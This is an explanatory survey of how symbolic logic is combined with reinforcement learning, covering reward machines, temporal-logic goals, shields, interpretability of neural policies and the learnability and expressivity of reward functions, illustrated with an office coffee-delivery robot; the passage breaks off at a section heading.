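# Symbolic logic and rules in reinforcement learning: rewards, policies, interpretability and verification

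## Reinforcement learning, logical rules, and the places where they meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Symbolic logic, which is much older, is a formal language for statements that are true or false, with rules for what follows from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) lists guided exploration, safety, explainability, performance and transfer to new environments among the reasons researchers combine the two. Part of the appeal is that anyone can read a rule such as "never drive into a plant", while a modern agent's decisions usually come from a neural network that people struggle to read.

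That rule comes from a small example used to explain the method in *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). A robot moves one square at a time around an office building drawn as a grid. It has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without breaking anything. The breakable objects are decorations in the paper and potted plants here.

### States, rewards and policies

The *state* is the agent's situation, which for the office robot is the square it occupies. An *action* is one of the robot's four moves. After each action the robot is in a new state, and a *reward function*, written by a programmer, returns a number called the *reward*, such as 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for every other step. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A real robot would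 see only part of the state, perhaps a camera image, and that part is its *observation*.

The agent's goal is a high total over time, with later rewards counting for less. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the *return* from that step on is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a case that fits the robot. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route wins by a little. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the robot would have no reason to set off for the coffee machine at all.

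A *policy* is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Some policies return a single action and others a probability for each. Training is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. One common method estimates a *Q-value* for every state and action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, a table of 400 numbers holds all the Q-values. After each step, the algorithm shifts one entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the new state. The policy is then to pick the move with the highest entry. As Toro Icarte and colleagues note, the table converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. There are far too many possible camera images for a table, so a neural network computes Q-values,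 or actions directly, from the image instead, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

### Why a neural policy is hard to read

A neural network is a long chain of additions and multiplications whose constants, the weights, are learned in training. Anyone can inspect the weights of a trained robot controller, but they carry no labels showing which of them represent, for example, a plant. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, give two reasons why analysing a network neuron by neuron works badly: there are too many neurons, and a single neuron rarely means anything on its own. They tried to make policies easier to interpret by penalising long-distance connections during training. Separate modules for movement along each axis emerged, with a moderate drop in return. However, the networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and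 the grids were no larger than four squares by four.

Larger networks can also be interpreted, at least in part. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They inspected all 96 channels of its internal memory by hand and found 59 that store the planned paths of the boxes and the agent. Erasing what those channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. They could also change the agent's next move almost at will by editing the channels that encode it. These results are strong evidence that they had read the plan correctly. However, they could not label 21 channels, and all this manual work was needed for a network that plays only one game on a ten-by-ten board.

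### Predicates, rules and the labelling function

A *predicate* is a named statement about the situation that is either true or false. The office robot needs three of them. `coffee` is true at the step when the robot reaches the coffee machine and takes a cup. `office` is true when the robot is at the office, and `plant` is true when it is on a square with a plant. Since `coffee` is true for only one step, any rule about what to do next also needs one stored bit, which flips at that step to record that the robot holds coffee.

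*Propositional* rules join whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". An example is "if `office` and not `plant`, the robot has arrived safely". *First-order* rules also have variables, which stand for any object of the right kind. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one for a grid game with locked doors:

`pickup(X) :- key(X), door(Y), samecolor(X, Y)`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and", so the agent should pick up X if X is a key, Y is a door and the two have the same colour. This line covers any number of keys and doors. With three of each, a propositional version would need nine rules, one for every pair. The office robot could use `forbidden(M) :- leads_to(M, S), plant_at(S)`, which rules out any move M that ends on a square S with a plant, wherever the plants are. *Logic + Reinforcement Learning + Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey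 by Bueff and Belle, uses "to ground" for replacing the variables with particular objects. This differs from the *grounding* that causes trouble later, which is the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it is meant to stand for.

The *labelling function* decides which predicates are true. As Toro Icarte and colleagues define it, it takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns the set of predicates that now hold. If the robot moves right onto the coffee machine's square, the output is {`coffee`}; on most steps it is the empty set. On a grid, the function can simply look up the square, but for a robot arm it needs measurements and a threshold. Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, count the gripper as "at the block" when it is above the block and the horizontal distance between them is below a threshold, which a person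 has to choose. With a camera, the labelling function might well be another neural network, which can be wrong. Papers often assume that a labelling function is available. For instance, *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) has the task designer define the predicates and assumes that functions exist to translate states and actions into them.

### Three places for logic

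One way to put the office robot's task into logic is through the reward. The designer gives a small reward, perhaps 0.1, the first time `coffee` is true, then 1 when `office` is true, and ends the run with no further reward as soon as `plant` is true. (Toro Icarte and colleagues reward only the delivery.) Arriving at the office without coffee should earn nothing, but the robot's square alone does not show whether it has been to the coffee machine. A reward machine, a small automaton that takes the predicates as input and outputs rewards, keeps track of this.

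Logic can also go into the policy. Two rules are almost enough for the robot. If it is not holding coffee, it takes the next step on the route to the machine, and if it is, it takes the next step on the route to the office. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* defines a symbolic policy this way, as a set of logical rules that map features of the situation to actions. Something still has to compute the routes and steer them around the plants. Many systems use a neural network for that part and rules for the rest.

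The remaining option leaves the policy unchanged and checks its output. If the network proposes a move to the right and there is a plant on that square, the check blocks the move and the robot has to make a different one. On a grid, looking one square ahead is enough. A heavy robot that needs two metres to brake needs a check that looks further ahead. A *shield* does this by blocking every action after which the safety rule could no longer be guaranteed.

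A reader learns different things from the same rule depending on whether it appears in the reward, the policy or the check. In the reward, "Never drive into a plant" records what the designer asked for. In the policy or the check, it describes what the robot will do, as long as `plant` is true when there is a plant.

### Logic during training and logic at every decision

The reward function is needed only during training. Afterwards, the robot chooses its moves using the trained network alone. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on the rewards from their automata, so an agent rewarded by a logical formula need not contain any logic. The office robot may have learned to go around plants because collisions earned nothing, but no part of it checks whether `plant` is true before a move, and in a rearranged office it may drive into one.

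Because the right move depends on whether the robot already has the coffee, the policy in their method takes two inputs, the state of the environment and the current state of the automaton. The labelling function and the automaton must therefore keep running after training to supply the second input. The rule is still not enforced, because the automaton's state is only another input and the network's weights determine how it responds.

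Rules about actions can also be used only during training. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses its key-and-door rule to bias which actions the agent tries while exploring, which affects the experience the network learns from. Each set of rules has a confidence level below 1 because the rules may be inaccurate, for example when another program learned them from earlier runs.

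Oswald and colleagues tested how much the timing matters by adding the same rules to the same learning systems in different ways. The rules specify when an agent may take an action that changes the world, such as picking up a key or closing a gripper. Grasping a block, for example, is legal only if the gripper is open, empty and at the block. In one version, the rules ran only after training, when they blocked illegal actions and triggered an action if it was the only legal one. In another, they ran both during and after training. In the last, a network learned to imitate the rules, and the agent then acted without the rules themselves.

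In a maze with a locked door and a hidden key, the agent without rules succeeded in 88.8% of attempts. Enforcing the rules throughout raised this to 98.2%. The learned imitation of the rules reached 93.8%, and adding rules after training reached 90.0%, but results for these two and the baseline varied by six to eight percentage points, so the smaller gains could be noise. On a robot-arm task that the baseline already solved about 97% of the time, no version improved the success rate, but training with the rules, whether enforced or imitated, cut the time needed to reach it from roughly 250,000 steps to 100,000. In a third test, on taxi routes through a real street network, the imitation did worst despite six times as much training, succeeding 64.0% of the time, compared with 68.4% and 70.8% for the others.

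Performance, then, depended mostly on having the rules during training, but the guarantee depends on running them at the moment of decision. In both versions that do this, an action covered by the rules cannot fire unless its conditions hold, and each firing can be traced to the conditions that allowed it. This assumes that the rules are correct and that the labelling function reports the predicates correctly. Even then, the learned imitation has no such guarantee, because its weights only approximate the rule and can drift from it. I think the office robot's owner should care more about this than about a few points of success rate. A network that has learned from a plant rule may behave for months exactly like one whose actions are checked against the rule, but it could still break the rule when the furniture moves.

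### A short history

The combination of logical rules and reinforcement learning is older than deep learning. Dzeroski, De Raedt and Driessens (2001), in *Relational Reinforcement Learning*, combined reinforcement learning with inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples, and tested it on stacking blocks. They described each state as a list of facts such as `on(a,b)` and `clear(a)`, and the agent could reuse what it had learned when it moved on to more complex arrangements. Deep reinforcement learning then developed separately. Networks that learned to play Atari video games appeared in 2013, and in February 2015 Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented an agent that worked from raw pixels, without predicates, and played at about the level of a professional games tester across 49 games. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*,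 explain that the older relational methods had trouble benefiting from deep learning because they relied on operations that are not differentiable, while neural networks learn by following derivatives. They proposed a policy of weighted first-order rules that gradient methods can train. Researchers were by then also combining logic and deep reinforcement learning in other ways, and papers on reward machines and on shields appeared at conferences in 2018. Most work since has put the logic in one place and studied only that placement, and Oswald and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared their three placements on the same rules.

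## Reward machines: rewards written as small automata

A reward machine uses a few named states to track whether the office robot already has the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues, who introduced reward machines in 2018, also wanted to give the agent access to the structure of its reward. Programmers write the reward function, but the agent normally receives only the resulting numbers. With access to the structure, the agent can use the fact that the coffee task has two stages, for example, to learn faster.

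### The machine for the office robot

A simple reward machine has five parts, ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the one in which every run starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the run.
- δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next state, where u is the present state and σ is the set of predicates that are true at this step.
- δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward for the step.

In the general version, each state outputs a reward function instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details that the predicates leave out, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

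The office robot's machine needs two ordinary states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee", and one terminal state. With a reward only for the delivery, the transitions are:

| State | Predicates | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | neither `coffee` nor `plant` | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | `coffee` and not `plant` | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | `plant` | end | 0 |
| u₁ | neither `office` nor `plant` | u₁ | 0 |
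| u₁ | `office` and not `plant` | end | 1 |
| u₁ | `plant` | end | 0 |

Suppose the robot takes one step along the corridor, reaches the coffee machine on the next step, and gets to the office three steps later. The labelling function outputs {}, {`coffee`}, {}, {}, {`office`}. The reward machine stays in u₀, moves to u₁, stays there for two steps and then ends the run with a reward of 1. In a failed run, the robot fetches the coffee in the same way but hits a plant on the fourth step. The output at that step is {`plant`}, and the run ends with a total reward of 0. If the robot goes to the office before fetching coffee, the labelling function outputs {`office`}, but the reward machine stays in u₀ and the run continues.

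### From a history-dependent reward to an ordinary one

A move's reward and the best move to make depend on the machine's state as well as the robot's square, so a table of Q-values with one entry per square and move is not enough. We can instead treat the pair (s, u), the robot's square and the machine's state, as the state of the problem. If action a takes the robot from s to s′, the new pair is (s′, δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))), where L is the labelling function. The new pair and the reward depend only on the present pair and the action, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process. On a grid of 100 squares, the table grows from 400 entries to 800. Any standard algorithm can fill it in, and Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this method as their baseline because it uses the machine as a memory and ignores the rest of its structure.

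### Three ways to use the structure

**Counterfactual experience.** Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. The baseline learns only that this earned nothing. But anyone who can read the machine can also work out what the same step would have earned in u₁, namely a reward of 1 and the end of the run. The algorithm therefore relabels every real step once for each machine state u, and shifts each entry Q(s, u, a) towards

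δᵣ(u, σ) + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′)

where u′ = δᵤ(u, σ) and the maximum is over the next action a′. (If the step ends the run, only the reward counts.) By the time the robot first finds coffee, it may already know the way to the office. The relabelled steps are not guesses, because the way the robot moves around the building does not depend on the machine's state. For this reason, Q-learning with counterfactual experience still converges to an optimal policy.

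The agent can also learn a separate sub-policy for each transition, such as one from u₀ to u₁ and another from u₁ to the end, along with a higher-level policy that chooses among them. A sub-policy gets a bonus when it triggers its own transition and can get a penalty when it triggers a different one. This breaks a long task into short ones, but each sub-policy ignores what comes after its own transition. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 6 from the office. The second route is shorter, at 11 steps against 15, but the coffee sub-policy goes to the first machine because it gets its bonus sooner there. The method can therefore settle on a suboptimal policy even when all the values are stored in a table.

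**Automatic reward shaping.** Shaping adds small intermediate rewards to make learning easier. It assigns each state u a number Φ(u), called its *potential*, and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine alone, as if the agent could make any predicate true at will. With γ = 0.9, the best choice in u₁ is `office`, so its value v\*(u₁) is 1. The best choice in u₀ is `coffee`, which earns nothing but leads to u₁, so v\*(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The terminal state has value 0. They set Φ(u) = −v\*(u), which gives potentials of −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for the terminal state.

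| Transition | Reward | Added by shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ to u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁, coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| u₁ to u₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| u₁ to end, delivery | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| u₀ to end, plant | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁ to end, plant | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

An ordinary step now earns slightly more with coffee than without, which encourages the robot to fetch it. Driving into a plant earns 0.9 or 1, but this doesn't make it the best choice, because the added terms sum to −Φ(u₀) = 0.9 over a whole run, whatever the robot does. Hitting a plant at once returns 0.9, and so does wandering forever, because 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + … = 0.9. Delivering the coffee on the tenth step returns 0.9 + 0.9⁹ = 1.29, so delivery is still the best policy.

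The theorem covers only the policy at the end of training. An agent whose Q-values start at zero gets 0.9 immediately for hitting a plant and only 0.09 for a safe step, so it may well seek out plants for part of training. The designers could not simply give the terminal state for hitting a plant a lower potential, because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

### What the early experiments found

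Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with the baseline in four simulated environments. The results are several years old and the tasks are small by current standards, but they show where each method works.

The first two environments were grids. In the first, an office, the agent learned four tasks at once, including delivering coffee and patrolling four locations. With counterfactual experience, the agent quickly reached optimal performance, well ahead of the baseline. The sub-policies learned faster at first but settled on worse solutions. The gap to the baseline was much larger in the second grid, modelled on the video game Minecraft, where the agent had to gather materials and craft objects in up to five stages. Shaping helped the baseline and counterfactual experience on the office grid, but it made the sub-policies worse.

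The third environment was a box of moving coloured balls, which the agent had to touch in a given order. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so neural networks replaced the tables. Learning from counterfactual experience again produced the best policies. When the agent learned all ten tasks together, shaping made every method worse.

The last environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. By the end of training, the agent trained with counterfactual experience completed 9 laps on average, and the agent using sub-policies completed about 6. The baseline was no better than random even after 30 million steps. The agent using sub-policies ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the one trained with counterfactual experience had learned to slow down before turning. In a second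 task, designed to favour the sub-policies, the robot had to run past a chain of markers and was rewarded only at the last one. Counterfactual experience helps little in such a task, because early steps earn nothing in almost any machine state. The agent using sub-policies reached the end in under 90 steps, whereas the one trained with counterfactual experience was unreliable and took 120 in some runs.

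Both methods need fewer steps in the environment but more computation per step, because they make one update for every machine state or every transition. The extra computation is worthwhile when the experience comes from a real robot, but less clearly so in a fast simulator.

### What a finite memory cannot count

A reward machine can express sequences, choices, loops and prohibitions, but it cannot count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent on a grid of letters must visit A some number of times N, then B once, and then C exactly N times. N changes from run to run and has no upper limit. A machine with ten states, for example, must end up in the same state after two different numbers of visits to A. From then on it treats the two runs alike, so it will reward the wrong number of Cs in at least one of them. If N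 never exceeds 50, a reward machine can express the task, but it needs a separate state for every count.

A *counting reward automaton* is a reward machine with one or more counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the predicates and whether each counter is zero, and it can raise or lower each counter by a fixed amount. The letter task then needs only two non-terminal states. In the first, every A adds 1 to the counter, and B moves the machine to the second, where every C subtracts 1. When the counter reaches zero, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the run ends. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which the counters never change. With two counters, the automaton is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard model of what any computer can compute.

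The automaton stays small, but the learning problem grows because the agent must also observe the counter. In runs of 100 steps, a single counter can make the table about 100 times larger, and a second counter multiplies it again. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension that can add less to the learning problem. It gives the machine a single stack, where the machine can add symbols but remove only the top one. In the paper's example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and leave by the way it came. Each move on the way in adds its direction to the stack. On the way out, each move must be the opposite of the top entry, which the machine then removes. The whole stack can take exponentially many forms, but the policy needs only the top entry, which has four possible directions. A machine with a stack can express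 more than a machine with one counter and less than a machine with two, which is enough for retracing a route or matching nested calls in a computer program.

### Where the machines come from

A machine with six transitions is easy to write by hand, but larger ones are laborious and easy to get wrong. Software can also translate a formula in temporal logic, the subject of the next section, into a machine. Another approach starts from a description of the available actions, what each requires and what each achieves. A planning program uses this description to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the machine rewards the agent for following it.

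A reward machine can require more than the task does. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. A machine based on the rope-bridge plan gives no credit for iron, even if the agent is next to some and the nearest grass is far away. The agent then learns the best policy for the machine, which may not be the best policy for the task. Varricchione and colleagues instead compute every plan, including every permissible order of steps, and build one machine that accepts them all. They prove that an optimal policy for this machine earns at least as much reward as an optimal policy for a machine based on any single plan. In three crafting tasks it earned more. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of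 actions, although they expect the action lists to be short in practice. The guarantee also covers only plans allowed by the description used for planning, so if that description omits rope bridges, the machine gives no credit for the steps specific to building one.

An agent can also infer the machine from experience while it learns its policy. It starts with a guessed machine and records the predicates and outcome of each run. When a run contradicts the guess, for example because the agent completed the task but the machine did not reach its success state, a search program looks for a new machine that fits all the records. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early example. It also points out that several machines can encode the same reward function. They agree on every sequence of predicates that can occur in the environment but may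 differ on sequences that cannot. A machine that gives the right rewards in the office where the robot trained can therefore give wrong ones in an office with a different layout, where other sequences may occur.

Most of these methods assume that the predicates are always right. A wrong predicate can contradict a correct machine, and the search then produces a wrong machine to explain the error. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses probabilities instead. If a coffee sensor is 99% accurate but only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, the probability that a coffee signal is correct is only 0.65. The agent therefore tracks how likely each machine state is, and its search program may leave doubtful records unexplained if that yields a simpler machine.

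On the coffee task, this method matched an agent given a correct hand-written machine, though it took longer to learn. An earlier method that assumed its sensors were accurate performed well without noise but much worse with it. When detections were only 80% reliable, the new method handled sequences of up to three locations, but its performance declined at four and dropped sharply at five, because error-free runs become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer.

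In one test where all the sensors were noisy, the learned machine beat the hand-written one. The hand-written machine allowed the robot to go straight from the start to success if `coffee` and `office` were true at the same step. Two simultaneous false alarms could therefore end a run early, and the small chance of this at each step added up over the run. A machine that is correct for perfect predicates may not be the best one when the predicates are imperfect.

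In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a reward machine for each task from a description and a picture. It also wrote the Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticised the draft over several rounds, and a person could correct it. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it learned about blue keys when a new machine has an instruction to pick up a red one.

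The resulting agent achieved nearly perfect rewards on three hard grid puzzles with keys and locked doors, while every baseline failed to make progress. The baselines included the same learning algorithm without the machine, a version with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. In a 3D world similar to Minecraft, the agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, whereas the same algorithm without the machine made almost no progress. The machine also raised the success rate on most of the robot-arm tasks. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that combined familiar steps, without further training.

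These results show that a drafted machine is much better than a single reward at the end, but not that it is as good as an expert's, since the main comparisons did not include a hand-written machine. Drafts also vary in quality. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had several open models write specifications for 1,000 tasks and used another language model to grade them. Larger models produced correct specifications more reliably, and one model was better at writing machines than labelling code. The researchers describe human checking as helpful but not strictly necessary. A machine with a few named states is much easier for a person to inspect than a learned reward network, though the labelling code needs checking as well.

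Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that ARM-FM builds its labelling functions from the environment's source code, which does not exist for a real kitchen or office. They instead use one model, Gemma 4, to draft the machine from a written task and to judge from images which predicates are true. In ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, 114 of the 120 drafts were equivalent to an expert's machine. The other six were malformed, which is easier to catch than a well-formed machine for the wrong task. When the experts supplied the predicates, all 120 drafts were correct.

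To test the labelling separately, Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained the policies with the experts' machines. On all 12 tasks, these policies succeeded more often than policies trained on the same model's judgement of the whole task. When the task was to visit three triangles in order, they succeeded 100% of the time, compared with at most 31% for the others. On 11 of the tasks, the model's labels led to about the same success rate as perfect labels. The exception was a robot-arm task, closing a drawer and a window and then locking both, where the success rate was 53% with the model's labels and 97% with perfect labels. The model was least reliable at recognising when the drawer and window were closed.

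## Goals written in temporal logic, and which of them can be learned

The usual language for goals that software can turn into automata is *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. It adds four operators for time to "and", "or" and "not":

- F a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later step.
- G a ("always"): a is true now and at every later step.
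- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before that.
- X a ("next"): a is true at the next step.

With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the office robot's task is

F(`coffee` ∧ F `office`) ∧ G ¬`plant`

The nesting fixes the order, because F `coffee` ∧ F `office` would also be true if the robot visited the office before the coffee machine. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, which never ends, so G ¬`plant` also forbids collisions after the delivery. To forbid them only until the delivery, a designer can write ¬`plant` U (`coffee` ∧ (¬`plant` U `office`)).

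Some goals have no end at all. If `charger` is true when the robot is at its charger, G F `charger` means that it keeps coming back there forever, and F G `charger` means that it eventually goes there and stays. (A later section covers experiments on how well people read such formulas.)

### From a formula to a reward

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that most papers follow. Software translates the formula into an automaton, pairs the automaton's state with the environment's state as is done for reward machines, attaches rewards to the pairs, and runs a standard learning algorithm on the result.

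The automaton is a *Büchi automaton*, a type that can evaluate endless runs. Some of its states are *accepting*, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The office formula needs four states: "no coffee yet", "has coffee", "delivered" and "failed". Only "delivered" is accepting, and the automaton stays there as long as the robot avoids plants. A collision at any time moves it permanently to "failed".

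F G `charger` is harder because nothing in the robot's surroundings shows that its final stay at the charger has begun. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) handles such formulas using automata with *jumps*. The policy gets one extra action, the jump, which has no physical effect but commits the robot to staying at the charger from then on. If the robot then leaves the charger, even for one step, it fails.

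The simplest reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state. It doesn't quite match the formula, since a robot can deliver the coffee, collect rewards for a hundred steps and then hit a plant. Discounting also penalises slow success, although the formula has no deadline. *Eventual discounting* addresses this second problem by applying the discount only at visits to accepting states. Jackermeier and Abate adapt an earlier theorem to show that the resulting policy's probability of satisfying the formula is at most 2 log(1/γ) × O below the highest possible, where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failed runs. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the bound is 0.10. With the same γ and O above 50, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

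### Which goals come with a guarantee

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a guarantee called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best one. The number of steps it takes depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, and grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and those two numbers. The guarantee must hold in every environment.

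Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula can have this guarantee if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Reach the office within 100 steps" is finitary. F `office` is not, because a robot that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive later. G ¬`plant` is not finitary either, because a robot that has avoided the plant for a million steps may still hit it on the next one.

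A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the office is upstairs and the lift has two unlabelled buttons. Each press of the right button takes the robot to the office with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Each press of the wrong one takes it, with the same probability, to a basement it cannot leave. The goal is F `office`. A robot that always presses the right button gets there with probability 1, however small p is, and one that always presses the wrong button never does. (The basement is essential. Without it, the robot could alternate between the buttons and would arrive sooner or later.)

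During training, the robot can restart from the lift any number of times. But until the lift moves, the two buttons look the same, and with p = 0.001 the first movement takes 1,000 presses on average. If the robot has seen no movement, it can only guess, and it guesses wrong half the time. It therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) presses to keep the chance of a wrong choice down to δ. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 presses when p = 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Because p is unknown to the robot, no number of presses fixed in advance is enough for every lift. Yang and colleagues show how to build a similar pair of environments for any formula that is not finitary.

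A deadline removes the problem. If the robot has only 100 presses to reach the office and p = 0.001, the right button succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.095. If p is one in a million, that probability falls to about 0.0001, so a robot that picks the wrong button loses almost nothing. The lifts that are hardest to learn about are therefore also those where a mistake matters least.

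Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for "always" goals. Their argument relies on the fact that a tiny change in a transition probability can change the probability of satisfying such a goal from 1 to 0. For example, if a robot must pass a plant on every round, forever, and its chance of a collision is exactly zero, G ¬`plant` holds with probability 1. If the chance is one in a billion per round, the robot will eventually collide, so the probability is 0. No finite amount of training guarantees that the learner can distinguish these two cases.

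Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on an environment like the lift, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy. The theorem is about the worst case, though, so it does not imply that robots fail at ordinary errands. If an engineer knows that no event that matters has a probability below 0.01, lifts with a smaller p can be ruled out, and about 160 presses are enough for δ = 0.1. Yang and colleagues list this kind of prior knowledge as one way to avoid the problem. The other ways are to use finitary goals, accept whatever tolerance the algorithm can reach in the time available, or replace LTL with a similar but less demanding logic.

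### What discounting buys, and what it changes

Discounting works much like a soft deadline. If the robot earns 1 on reaching the office, the right button is worth

p + γ(1 − p)p + γ²(1 − p)²p + … = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.001/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 0.09. For a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the robot may now press either button, because even the wrong one is within 0.1 of the best. As p shrinks further, the value approaches zero. The learner can ignore events too rare to matter within a few hundred steps, which is why PAC guarantees are possible for discounted rewards.

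But discounting has changed the goal from "reach the office" to "reach the office soon". Suppose there is also a goods lift that works on the first press with probability 0.2 and otherwise traps the robot for good. Its discounted value is 0.2, more than twice that of the right button. A robot that maximises discounted value therefore takes the goods lift and fails four times out of five, although the other lift would certainly have got it to the office eventually.

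Raising the discount factor above γ = 0.996 corrects this case by making the right button worth more than the goods lift. With p = 0.0001, however, γ would have to exceed 0.9996, and the designer doesn't know p. Alur and colleagues prove that for a goal as simple as F `office`, there are environments in which no discounted reward gives the right optimal policy for all possible transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. They also describe translations that work for any LTL formula once a parameter is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown probabilities.

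Another option is to maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. If the robot earns 1 at every step after its first arrival, the average is 1 whether the journey took ten steps or ten million. Alur and colleagues show that this gives exactly the optimal policies for "eventually" and "always" goals. However, it brings back the sensitivity to tiny probabilities, and the PAC guarantee is lost. Averages also fail for G F `charger`. A robot that recharges once every million steps satisfies that formula completely, but a reward for recharging would favour a robot that recharges constantly and has a 1% chance of breaking down at the start. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine using averages works for this goal in every environment.

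### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

These mismatches involve probabilities and endless time, but no reward function can express some tasks even in tiny environments that the designer fully understands. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They let the designer describe a task as a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether some reward function makes exactly those policies optimal.

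One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. It could describe a robot patrolling a loop with two junctions, A and B. At each junction, the robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right. The designer wants it to go left at exactly one junction and doesn't mind which, so two policies are acceptable: left at A and right at B, or right at A and left at B. If both are optimal, then left is a best move at A, because the first policy goes left there, and at B, because the second policy does. With an ordinary reward, any combination of best moves is also optimal, so going left at both junctions must earn just as much, although the designer ruled it out.

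One bit of memory solves this, as in the coffee task. A reward machine can record which way the robot went at A and give a reward only if the robot goes the other way at B.

Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample is less worrying, because few designers would need to distinguish the policies it involves. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that the two policies differ only in a state neither ever reaches, so no reward can distinguish them.

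The problem also arises in cases that aren't contrived. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, some of the sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment, which a designer rarely has. They prove that even if a task is expressible in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later gave exact conditions for expressibility, rather than counterexamples, under three ways of ranking policies.

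### Scoring how well a run satisfies a formula

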